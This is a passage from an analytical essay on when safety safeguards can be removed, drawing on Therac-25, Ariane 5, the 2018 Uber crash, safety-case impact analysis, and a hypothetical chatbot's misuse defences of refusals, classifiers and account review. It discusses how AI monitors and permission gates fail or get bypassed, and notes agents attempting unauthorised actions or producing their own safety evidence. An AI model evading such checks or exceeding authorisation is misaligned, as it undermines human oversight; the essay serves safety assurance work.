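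The masking argument seems mistaken because some of the field experience may have come from machines with hardware interlocks, such as the Therac-20. The absence of injuries on those machines could not show that the software would be safe without interlocks. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) explains that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, and that the flaws that killed people on the Therac-25 were not dangerous on the Therac-20's hardware.

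Later claims about the machine's safety were also poorly supported. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and redesigned the mechanism. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at Yakima later cited that claim as a reason they had not suspected the machine when a patient developed burns in December 1985. AECL also told the staff that there had apparently been no similar injuries, even though it knew about Hamilton.

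An independent consultant and the Canadian regulator both recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. AECL did not fit one at the time, but according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the Hamilton clinic installed its own. After the second Yakima accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not be relied on and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. Even then, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 paper, AECL's new analysis used a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software error, which AECL justified by the software's past performance. But AECL did add interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

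Only the two Tyler accidents are firmly linked to the fault that the Therac-20's interlocks had masked. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any single cause, and they also criticise the cryptic error messages, the thin testing and AECL's failure to follow up reports. AECL reused old software in a new design that lacked some of the old protection, much as RobotCorp would have done by using Gemini 2.5 without Google's oversight. AECL never removed an interlock from a working machine, but one of Leveson and Turner's lessons is that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

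### A workaround at Anthropic

Engineers at Anthropic ran into a much milder form of masking in 2025. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. According to the company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's code sometimes dropped a token when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, was zero. The engineers added a workaround in December 2024.

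A mismatch in numerical precision caused part of the problem. The models computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chips, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most probable, and the true top token was sometimes dropped from consideration.

On 26 August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code that picks tokens and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been masking. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported that the bug affected one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

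This failure affected quality rather than safety. Users got worse answers, and Anthropic titled its public incident report *Model output quality*. The workaround wasn't a safeguard against harm either. The engineers removed it because they thought the problem it was meant to solve had gone, which is a better reason than convenience. Even if they were right about that problem, the workaround also had an effect nobody had intended. The same could be true of a safeguard whose original purpose has lapsed.

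The models' ability to recover from mistakes hid some of the damage. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the postmortem, Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

### What two campaigns a year can show

Only about two misuse campaigns a year reach account review at the chatbot company. Suppose the reviewers catch both in their first year. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching both is (1 − m)². That chance falls to 5% when m is about 78%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 78%. A team that misses three campaigns in four would still catch both one time in 16.

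After n catches and no misses, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Campaigns caught, with no misses | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Time needed at two a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1 year |
| 5 | 45% | 2.5 years |
| 14 | 19% | 7 years |
| 59 | 5% | About 30 years |

The company's safety case claims a miss rate of 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 20%, the reviewers would have to catch 14 campaigns in a row, since 0.8¹³ is about 0.055 and 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. In normal operation that would take seven years, by which time the staff, the model and the attackers would all have changed. If the reviewers missed one campaign, the company would need 22 campaigns in total. The reviewers' true miss rate would also have to be well below 20%, because a team that missed 20% would catch 14 in a row only about 4% of the time.

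Improving the early layers leaves even less evidence about the later ones. If the classifier missed 0.2% of campaigns instead of 2%, only one every five years would reach account review, and it would take 70 years for 14 to get there.

The company might point to the absence of harm instead. It expects 0.4 successful campaigns a year with every layer working, and would expect 2 if account review stopped working altogether. If campaigns arrive at random, the chance of a year without a success is e^(−0.4), or 67%, when review works and e^(−2), or 14%, when it doesn't. A harmless year is therefore some evidence that review works. With the better classifier, though, the two chances would be 96% and 82%, so a harmless year would be very weak evidence.

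All these figures assume the company knows about every campaign. A campaign that gets past all three layers may leave no record, so "two caught out of two" could be two out of three.

While the classifier works, not knowing the reviewers' miss rate matters little, because a rate anywhere between zero and 78% means between zero and 1.6 successes a year. Without the classifier, 100 campaigns a year would reach the reviewers, and the same range would mean between zero and 78 successes. The number could be higher still, because the reviewers would also lose the classifier's flags.

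### Proof tests

A company can run a proof test instead of waiting for real campaigns. The test makes a safeguard act, to reveal faults that normal operation would not show. Hospitals did something like this in the 1980s. Leveson and Turner quote a 1987 report in which the physicist J. A. Rawlinson wrote that many users tested at least the safety interlocks when they commissioned a new machine.

To test account review, another team could open 14 accounts and, without warning the reviewers, use them to run simulated campaigns that get past the classifier. If the reviewers caught all 14, the company would have its evidence within weeks. But to learn how review would perform without the classifier, the testers would also have to withhold the classifier's flags from the reviewers. An ablation test goes further by switching off one safeguard and testing the whole system.

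One round of tests isn't enough, because new faults can appear afterwards. If hidden faults arise at a steady rate λ, and only a test every τ years reveals them, each fault goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The safeguard is then out of action for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

λτ / 2

For example, if account review breaks once every five years on average and the company tests it once a year, it is broken about 10% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to under 1%, if each test finds the fault and someone repairs it immediately.

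Rare faults can easily survive testing. If each press of the Therac-25's "set" button landed on a random pass through the routine, 100 presses would have had a 68% chance of missing the fault behind the 1987 accident. It would have taken 766 presses to have a 95% chance of finding it. Testers can also fail to reproduce the conditions that matter, as AECL's engineers did at Tyler. Edward Miller, the FDA official who reviewed the accidents, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. He concluded that designers must also prevent such errors from causing a catastrophe.

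Adaptive attackers are a harder problem. Suppose one way of disguising an account fools the reviewers every time, and none of the 14 test campaigns uses it. The company would report an upper bound of 19%, but an attacker who found the disguise would succeed on every attempt that got as far as account review. A red team that searches for such methods makes the test more realistic but may still overlook one that attackers later find. A safety case should therefore describe the 19% as a bound on the miss rate for campaigns like those in the test.

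Tests can also be dangerous. Reason notes that the test plan at Chernobyl required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and that they later disabled the reactor's remaining defences as they improvised. A proof test that requires other safeguards to be off is itself a relaxation, even if it lasts only an hour.

### Is masking just what layers are for?

An engineer could reply that the layers are doing their job, since a second layer is there in case the first fails. Because of the interlocks, a deadly software fault on the Therac-20 only blew a fuse. This protected patients, even though the fault stayed hidden.

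Redundancy lowers risk, so masking is a poor reason to have fewer layers. But redundancy perhaps lowers risk by less than multiplying the layers' failure rates suggests, because people may stop looking for faults. One Therac-25 operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

Whether a layer can be removed safely depends on how good the remaining layers are. As long as the Therac-20's interlocks worked, they would have protected patients from the data-entry fault if the software contained it, so years without an injury were no reason to think the software was sound. The better an interlock works, the less an injury-free record can show about whether the machine would be safe without it.

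The layers behind a safeguard may be sound, and a company that refused every removal for fear of hidden faults would keep useless safeguards. It can start by looking at what the safeguard has been catching, as Borger did with the fuses. The chatbot's classifier stops 98 campaigns a year that have already got past the model's refusals. Each one is a recorded failure of the refusals, and the company will stop getting these records if it deletes the classifier.

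## Tracing a removal through the safety argument

If the chatbot company deletes its classifier, someone has to find the parts of the safety case that are no longer true. Engineers call this change-impact analysis. Much later work on it builds on a method that Kelly and McDermid published in 1999 in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. They concluded from the literature and talks with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce that engineers struggled to tell whether a small change mattered, to follow its knock-on effects through long text documents, and to justify leaving a section unchanged. Safety case authors often hadn't written down their assumptions, so others had to reconstruct them later.

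The method has five steps:

1. Notice that something in the world no longer matches the safety case.
2. Find the claims, evidence and context that refer to it directly, and put a cross through each one on the GSN diagram.
3. Follow the arrows from each cross to find what else the change might affect.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Rework the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards, until every claim rests on evidence again.

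A safeguard can also weaken gradually, which is harder to notice than a deliberate removal. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns train drivers when they pass a signal at danger. The safety case assumes that drivers will react to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the assumption becomes false even though the equipment hasn't changed.

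In the third step, a cross on a claim or a piece of evidence casts doubt on the claims above it, whatever supports it, and its context. A cross on an assumption or other context casts doubt on the claim it qualifies and on everything beneath that claim. These rules are deliberately pessimistic, so an engineer then reviews the results and dismisses the items that the change doesn't affect. A wrong dismissal can hide all the damage further along the path, so Kelly and McDermid suggest writing the justification for each dismissal on the diagram.

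To repair the argument, engineers can weaken a claim, narrow the conditions under which it holds, or find new evidence. Each repair may damage another part of the argument, so engineers have to trace its effects too.

One of the paper's examples is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. The claim that it does rests on an analysis of the code, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and on tests, in which the slowest response was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool and cross out the analysis, which puts the 2.7-second claim in doubt and possibly the 5-second claim too. But the tests still support the 5-second claim, with time to spare. The engineers could leave the argument in this weaker state, although rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool is probably better. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would update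 the 2.7-second claim and the 5-second claim would stand. Kelly and McDermid call the margin between the worst case and the limit a "crumple zone", because it absorbs a change before it reaches the claims above.

### The GSN-IA algorithm

Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, turned the tracing into an algorithm called GSN-IA, short for GSN Impact Assessment. It needs five inputs:

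- S, a model of the old system,
- S′, a model of the new system,
- D, the change between them, as lists of the components that engineers added, deleted and modified,
- A, the safety case, drawn in GSN,
- R, the traceability links, which record the components that each part of the safety case refers to.

It also needs a "slicer", a routine that starts from some parts of a model and finds all the other parts that depend on them. The algorithm then works as follows:

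1. Drop the links in R that don't apply to the new system.
2. Slice both system models, starting from the changed components, to find every component that the change could affect.
3. Follow the links from all those components to the safety case. The elements at the other end go on a "recheck" list.
4. Follow the links from the deleted and modified components alone. The elements at the other end go on a "revise" list.
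5. Slice the safety case. From each element on the revise list, move one arrow in every direction, or, for context, to everything that inherits it, and add what turns up to the recheck list. From each element on the recheck list, keep moving upwards, from evidence to claims and from claims to the claims they support.
6. Label every element.

"Revise" means the element refers to something that has changed, so its wording may be wrong. "Recheck" means the wording may be fine, but the claim may no longer be true or the evidence valid. All other elements are marked "reuse".

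Kokaly and colleagues tried this on a car's powered sliding door, which must not move when the car is going faster than 15 km/h. A control unit checks the speed before it starts the door's motor, and a redundant switch on the motor's power line also checks the speed. They deleted the switch, so D contained only one deleted component. The algorithm labelled four claims and four pieces of evidence "revise" and four other elements "recheck".

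One recheck covered a claim about the control unit, which nobody had altered. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, grades how rigorously engineers must build and test a part, from A (least) to D (most). The door's safety goal needed grade C, but because two independent parts shared the work, the standard let engineers build the control unit to grade B and the switch to grade A. Without the switch, the control unit has to meet grade C alone, and the tests that were good enough for grade B no longer suffice. Removing one safeguard can therefore invalidate the evidence for another by raising the grade the remaining one has to meet.

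The algorithm flags more than it needs to. Kokaly and colleagues cite a study in which engineers spent 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis and complained of information overload, so false alarms matter. One of their six refinements links components to individual terms in a claim instead of the whole claim. In the door example, this cut the estimated repair effort from 48 units to 28, counting each revision as two units and each recheck as one.

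Another refinement seems risky for layered safeguards. If a claim needs only one of several supporting claims to be true, the refined algorithm doesn't flag it for rechecking while at least one of them remains untouched. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in the claim may still fall. Suppose a company claims that at least one of its five layers will stop any attack. It could delete four of them, one at a time, and the algorithm would never flag that claim.

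### Finding stale evidence

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed a simpler check that uses version numbers. Each piece of evidence carries an input manifest, a list of the things that engineers used to produce it and the version of each:

m = {(a₁, v₁), (a₂, v₂), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}

The evidence is out of date if any input aᵢ now has a version later than vᵢ. Programmers use the same idea to decide which parts of a program to rebuild.

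In their example, software estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. Running out can be dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes. Engineers remove one of the software's five threads (parts that run side by side) and give its tasks to another, which produces version 1.1 of the architecture. An earlier analysis had shown that the threads couldn't get stuck, but its manifest lists an older version, so a tool could flag the analysis. Manifests could also reveal indirect effects. If an analysis of how a component fails uses life tests, and a fault tree uses that analysis, new life tests would make the fault tree suspect too. Jaradat and colleagues had not yet built or tested such a tool.

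This check handles deletion poorly because a deleted classifier never gets a later version number. The fuel example avoids this problem because its manifest lists the whole architecture. A manifest for an AI safeguard test should likewise list the entire configuration, including thresholds and exemptions, so that any relaxation produces a new version.

Frequent updates cause the opposite problem. The developer in the misuse safety case retrains its classifiers every 24 hours, so all the evidence about them would be out of date by the next day. Engineers would soon ignore a warning that appeared every morning. The developer would need a rule for which changes matter, such as one that accepts routine retraining if a standard set of tests still gives the same results. Kokaly and colleagues propose something similar, a table in which experts record which kinds of change each link is sensitive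 to.

### Deleting the chatbot's classifier

Suppose the chatbot company's top claim is that no more than one misuse campaign a year succeeds. The company has run the proof test of account review, and the reviewers caught all 14 simulated campaigns while receiving the classifier's flags as usual. It has also mapped its dependencies and added them to its system model. GSN-IA would label the safety case like this:

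| Element | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: at most one success a year | Recheck | The strategy beneath it has changed |
| Strategy: multiply the number of campaigns by the failure rates of refusals, classifier and review | Revise | It names the classifier |
| Claim: at most 1,000 campaigns a year | Recheck | It supports the top claim through the changed strategy |
| Evidence: analysts' estimate of campaign numbers | Reuse | No recorded link to the classifier |
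| Claim: refusals miss at most 10% | Recheck | The classifier finds jailbreaks for the model's training |
| Evidence: red-team test of refusals | Recheck | The same dependency |
| Claim: classifier misses at most 2% | Revise | The classifier no longer exists |
| Evidence: tests of the classifier | Revise | The classifier no longer exists |
| Claim: account review misses at most 20% | Recheck | Reviewers relied on the classifier's flags |
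| Evidence: 14 simulated campaigns, all caught | Recheck | Reviewers had the flags during the test |

Nine of the ten elements need attention, so the labels alone don't narrow the work much. The reasons are more useful because an engineer can see from them what to look for.

If the company hadn't added the dependencies to its model, the tests of refusals and of account review would both have been labelled "reuse". The claim about account review would still have been labelled "recheck", because it supports the top claim through the changed strategy. But an engineer who rechecked it would have found 14 catches out of 14, with the evidence labelled as still good, and might well have kept the 20% figure.

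Even with the dependencies in the model, the one "reuse" label, on the estimated number of campaigns, may be wrong. The analysts made that estimate while the classifier was running, and more people may attempt campaigns once it is removed. The company's model describes its own system but not the attackers, so it has no link from the classifier to the number of campaigns for the algorithm to follow.

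The company now has to repair the argument. It could weaken the top claim, but going by the earlier guess for review without flags, the claim would have to allow 90 successes a year instead of one. It could narrow the conditions, for example by selling only to organisations it has vetted, which might reduce the number of campaigns. It could also look for new evidence about account review, but as with the car door, the remaining safeguard has to meet a higher standard. With the classifier running, the reviewers could miss one of the two campaigns that reached them each year without breaking the top claim, whereas without it they could miss only one in 100. To show with 95% confidence that their miss rate is at most 1%, they would have to catch 299 simulated campaigns in a row without flags. If the true miss rate is anywhere near 90%, they will almost certainly fail this test, and the top claim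 fails too. The company should then keep the classifier or find a replacement, and trace the effects of the replacement in the same way.

Deleting the output classifier would also affect less obvious parts of the published misuse case. C3 would be false, because it says the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence that the red team faces safeguards no stronger than the real ones would also be false, since Clymer and colleagues state that the two sets differ only in how often the developer patches them. The developer would need to recheck its estimate of how much time attackers lose to bans, because bans rely on the classifiers' logs. C2 would still be true, because it says only that risk stays low *if* the safeguards stay in place. An engineer who checked only whether C2 was true could therefore miss that it no longer supported the top claim.

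### Automating the analysis

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, 2021) reviews 26 approaches to automating this work from research between 2000 and 2020. Most gave false alarms, and 15 did not trace a change's effects beyond the elements it affects directly. Only two could estimate the size of an effect. None handled a change in an assumption about the system's surroundings, so engineers had to check by hand everything that depended on that assumption. In industry, the whole process was still manual.

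In December 2024, Cârlan and other colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, with a management system to help keep them up to date as the AI changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* built on this in January 2026 by proposing to connect claims to live measurements. One tool would update the safety case after each round of design or testing, another would let regulators check it, and a registry would store the approved versions. The paper also notes that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The application's owner may then never learn that there is a change to analyse, and no in-house tool can fully solve this problem.

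Other researchers have extended the algorithms. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) restated GSN-IA in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and adapted it to product lines, which are families of products that share most of their parts. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), Murphy, Viger and colleagues built a tool that analyses the safety cases of a whole family at once and tried it on a line of medical devices. Their method has to give the same answer for each product as a separate analysis would. An AI company that gives different customers different safeguards has a similar problem. If it can switch ten safeguards on or off separately, it has up to 1,024 configurations, too many to analyse one at a time.

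Language models could also help with impact analysis. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists what existing LLM tools do for safety cases, such as drafting them, assessing them and raising objections, but the list doesn't include impact analysis. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) tested language models on the related task of identifying which of a system's written requirements a change affects. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and engineers had to inspect only 3.0% of all requirements. With extra domain knowledge, it found 95.8%, and engineers had to inspect 3.4%.

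Newer models would probably miss fewer dependencies, but missing even one could matter a great deal when a company removes a safeguard. GSN-IA makes the opposite mistake, flagging too much among the dependencies it has on record. A language model reads the text itself, so it might find a dependency that nobody recorded. It would make sense to run both and check whatever either one flags.

Live measurements can be misleading when a safeguard is removed. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to automatically adjust confidence in each claim as performance data arrive from the running system. This could reveal a safeguard that is slowly getting worse. But if the chatbot company measured misuse by counting the answers its classifier blocked, the count would drop to zero on the day the company deleted the classifier, which could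 look like an improvement.

AI agents may make this harder. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), safety cases traditionally assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people control changes. Agents can rewrite code and prompts and select or produce the evidence, perhaps faster than people can update the argument by hand.

### Ariane 5

All these methods depend heavily on what somebody has recorded. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 is a good test of that weakness, because it failed over an assumption that was nearly impossible to find. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a missing software protection.

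The rocket had two units that measured its position and movement, one active and one in reserve, with identical hardware and software. The software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. A larger number would cause an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any error.

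Engineers had looked for this kind of problem and found seven variables that could cause it. Because they aimed to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity, they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The reserve unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

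The routine served no purpose at the time. It was designed to align the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had needed to do once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found several missed opportunities to discover the fault:

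- Nobody had fully analysed what values the variable could reach if the routine kept running after lift-off.
- The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification, so the tests of the units didn't include it.
- In 1992, the project decided to use simulated units in its full-system tests, partly because the real ones would already have passed their own tests.
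- The board found no reference in the source code to the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected. With so much other documentation, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers.

In the software used on Ariane 5, engineers had exempted three variables from protection to save computing capacity; they had not removed a working protection. The reason for one of those exemptions stopped being true when the rocket changed from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5.

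GSN-IA probably wouldn't have caught this, because the relevant change was the new flight path, and a system model based on the units' specification wouldn't have contained a flight path. Version numbers wouldn't have helped either. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables, so an accurate manifest for that analysis wouldn't have listed a flight path that could go out of date. A written assumption such as "horizontal velocity stays within Ariane 4's range while this routine runs" might have been enough if someone had compared it with the new rocket. Similarly, the board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and give the documents that justify the code the same attention as the code.

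Change-impact analysis mostly finds what engineers already know. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a GSN diagram records only some dependencies and may omit, for example, that one piece of evidence relies on another. Kokaly and colleagues describe their algorithm as sound, meaning that it never misses an affected element, but it can't follow a link that nobody has recorded. "Reuse" should therefore mean only that there is no recorded reason to look again. The analysis is still worth doing, because in a large safety case engineers easily overlook things that somebody once knew and wrote down.

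Engineers have to run the changed system under realistic conditions to find the unrecorded dependencies. After the accident, engineers ran the measuring units' software on the ground with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed the same way it had in the air.

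## Arguments for removing a safeguard, and the evidence each needs

Impact analysis tells the chatbot company what it would have to prove again after deleting its classifier, but not whether deleting it is a good idea. For that the company needs an argument, and most of the arguments people make fall into five groups:

- the safeguard adds nothing,
- something else now does its job,
- the danger has shrunk,
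- the safeguard itself does harm,
- the added risk is worth the benefit.

A product manager may argue for removing a classifier because it rarely catches anything, the new model refuses more anyway, and users hate the delay. Each of these arguments needs its own evidence.

### "No worse than before" and "still acceptable"

An argument for removing a safeguard can conclude either that the system will be at least as safe as before or that it will still be safe enough. The second is the usual claim in a safety case, but some rules require the first. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples: French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as the old one, and the FDA has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

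Suppose the chatbot company swaps its classifier for a faster one that misses 4% of misuse campaigns instead of 2%. If nothing else changes, successful campaigns double from 0.4 a year to 0.8, so the system is worse than before but still acceptable, because the company's limit is one a year.

Now suppose new tests show that the old classifier had been missing 10% all along, which means 2 successes a year. The system was already unacceptable, and it would remain so with a faster replacement that also misses 10%, even though the replacement is no worse than the old classifier.

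Comparing two systems is often easier than measuring either one, so "no worse than before" is an attractive claim. The comparison must use the old safeguard's actual performance, and any flaws in the old system carry over to the new one.

### When a safeguard seems to add nothing

To argue that a safeguard adds nothing, a company has to show that other layers would stop everything harmful that it stops, that no other layer relies on it, and that both will stay true once people know it is gone. The usual evidence, a log with few catches, is weak because it doesn't record what the other layers would have done. A classifier that makes 98 catches a year could be redundant if account review would have made the same 98, and account review that makes only two could be essential if nothing else would have made them.

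Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that adding an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action by itself normally can't raise a system's probability of failure, because the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. The exceptions are rare cases where the addition itself causes trouble. By the same reasoning, removing such a monitor can at best leave the system as safe as it was. A test of whether a safeguard adds nothing should therefore look for situations that the full system handles and the reduced one doesn't.

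An ablation test measures a safeguard's effect directly by comparing results with and without it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) in effect ran one on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its "auto mode" uses a classifier to block actions that seem dangerous or exceed what the user authorised. The same model attempted 128 tasks, most of them ambiguous about what the user had authorised, once in auto mode and once with permission checks off. It completed 32.8% safely with the classifier and 29.7% without it.

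That is a difference of four tasks, which could easily be chance, but it doesn't show that the classifier adds nothing. Safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4% on tasks that involved restarting services, and hardly changed on the other three kinds of task. The classifier also blocked 27 of the 142 unsafe actions that the agent attempted. The score falls when the classifier blocks a legitimate step, so it combines the protection the classifier provides with the disruption it causes. An ablation test meant to support a removal should measure the harm itself, separately for each kind of hazard.

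The test also has to be large enough. Switching off the chatbot's account review while the classifier is running would raise successes from 0.4 to 2 per 1,000 campaigns. Testers would need about 1,500 simulated campaigns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so a few dozen runs without a success would give them almost no information.

### Uber's substitute for emergency braking

A substitute has to cover the same hazards as the old safeguard, and it has to work when every safeguard before it has failed. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how a substitute can look adequate on paper but meet neither requirement.

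On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the safeguards that were missing. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system. Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and no rule set which command the brakes would follow if the systems sent conflicting ones.

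Uber's system had its own emergency braking, but it was weaker than Volvo's in some respects. It used less than the car's full braking force, and it braked hard only if that would prevent the crash, not to reduce the impact. It also waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking, to reduce false alarms. Uber relied mainly on the human operator to step in.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and the change let the company run more cars. By the time of the crash, the remaining operator had to make up for the loss of both Volvo's automatic braking and the second operator.

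The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian and recognised an emergency only at 1.2 seconds. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent it.

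An attentive operator might therefore have been a good enough substitute, but people are very bad at watching for rare failures in automated systems, and they get worse as the systems get more reliable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber also had evidence that its operators were not always attentive. In the eleven months to February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

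Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on, varying the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 runs and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it may overstate how well the braking works, but a British track test with a crash dummy gave similar results. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching off Volvo's systems without replacing everything they did.

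Uber had a real technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking. After the crash, it resolved the conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority, and it left Volvo's braking on. It also went back to two operators. Listing everything the old safeguard did, and what would now do each job, could have exposed the gap before the car went on the road.

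### How sure a company must be of a replacement

Even a careful comparison leaves some doubt about whether a replacement is really as good. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much that doubt matters. Let p be the known probability that the old system fails when someone needs it, and c the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the new system is no worse, it fails with probability p at most. If it is worse, nothing rules out that it fails every time. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most

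c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − c(1 − p)

In the chatbot example, 0.4 successes in 1,000 campaigns gives p = 0.0004. If the company replaced all its safeguards and was 95% confident that the new ones were no worse, the bound would be 0.0504, or about 50 successes a year. At 99% confidence it would still be about 10. To keep the bound below one a year, the company would need to be 99.94% confident. At 95% or 99% confidence, the old system's excellent record barely affects the bound, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the new safeguards are worse.

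The bound is deliberately based on the worst case, and a company can lower it by ruling that case out. If it replaces only the classifier and can show that the model's refusals will still stop 90% of campaigns, the worst possible failure rate is 10% instead of 100%. The bound at 95% confidence then falls from 50 successes a year to about 5.

Testing the replacement lowers it further, but Littlewood and colleagues found that an assessor can be too optimistic even when certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one. This can happen if the assessor starts from their beliefs about the old system and updates them on the new system's test results. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The new system's rate is 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so it is never worse. It then passes 100 tests. An assessor who started from the old system's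 odds would expect a failure rate of 0.10%, because 100 clean tests practically rule out 10%. The correct expectation is 0.36%, because the improvement made the remaining flaw harder for tests to find, and 100 clean tests don't rule out a rate of 1%.

The confidence c needs evidence too. Salako and colleagues point out that building the new system with better methods only supports a claim about what those methods usually produce. This particular replacement could be unusually poor, or the old system unusually good. The same applies to a newer classifier from a better training process until someone tests it and the old classifier on the same attacks.

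### When the danger has shrunk

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an AI agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to the company, better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the potential damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. Anyone who argues that the risk has fallen therefore has to consider both. If failures become ten times rarer but each does fifty times the damage, expected harm rises fivefold.

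Another argument for removing a safeguard is that a mistake would now do less damage. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which limits where the agent can write and blocks network access by default, and let the agent run inside it with 84% fewer permission prompts. The argument depends on the sandbox enforcing these limits, and on the user being able to accept losing the work inside it. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable and that a part it built itself failed, so attack testing should concentrate on the custom parts.

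With misuse, it is harder to tell whether the danger is low because of the safeguard or would be low without it. If campaigns against the chatbot fell from 1,000 a year to 300, the classifier might have driven the attackers away, and they could return if it were removed. Better evidence would come from a source the classifier doesn't affect, such as the number of attacks on similar services without one.

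Even a real fall may be too small. Salako and colleagues write the probability of failure as

t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

where each t is the share of demands of a certain type and each q is the chance that the system fails on that type. They compare a harsh environment with a gentler one, and the comparison works because only the shares change. Removing a safeguard also raises some of the q's. With 300 campaigns a year and no classifier, the chatbot company would expect 300 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 27 successes, using the earlier guess that reviewers without flags miss 90%. Campaigns would have to fall to 11 a year to keep successes below one.

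### Permission prompts that people click through

A company that wants to remove a safeguard because it does harm has to show that the harm outweighs the protection and that no smaller change would fix the problem. Claude Code's permission prompts are a good test case because Anthropic has measured both the harm they do and the protection they provide.

Frequent prompts do harm by teaching people to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were safe. The relevant measure is how many of the dangerous actions people stop.

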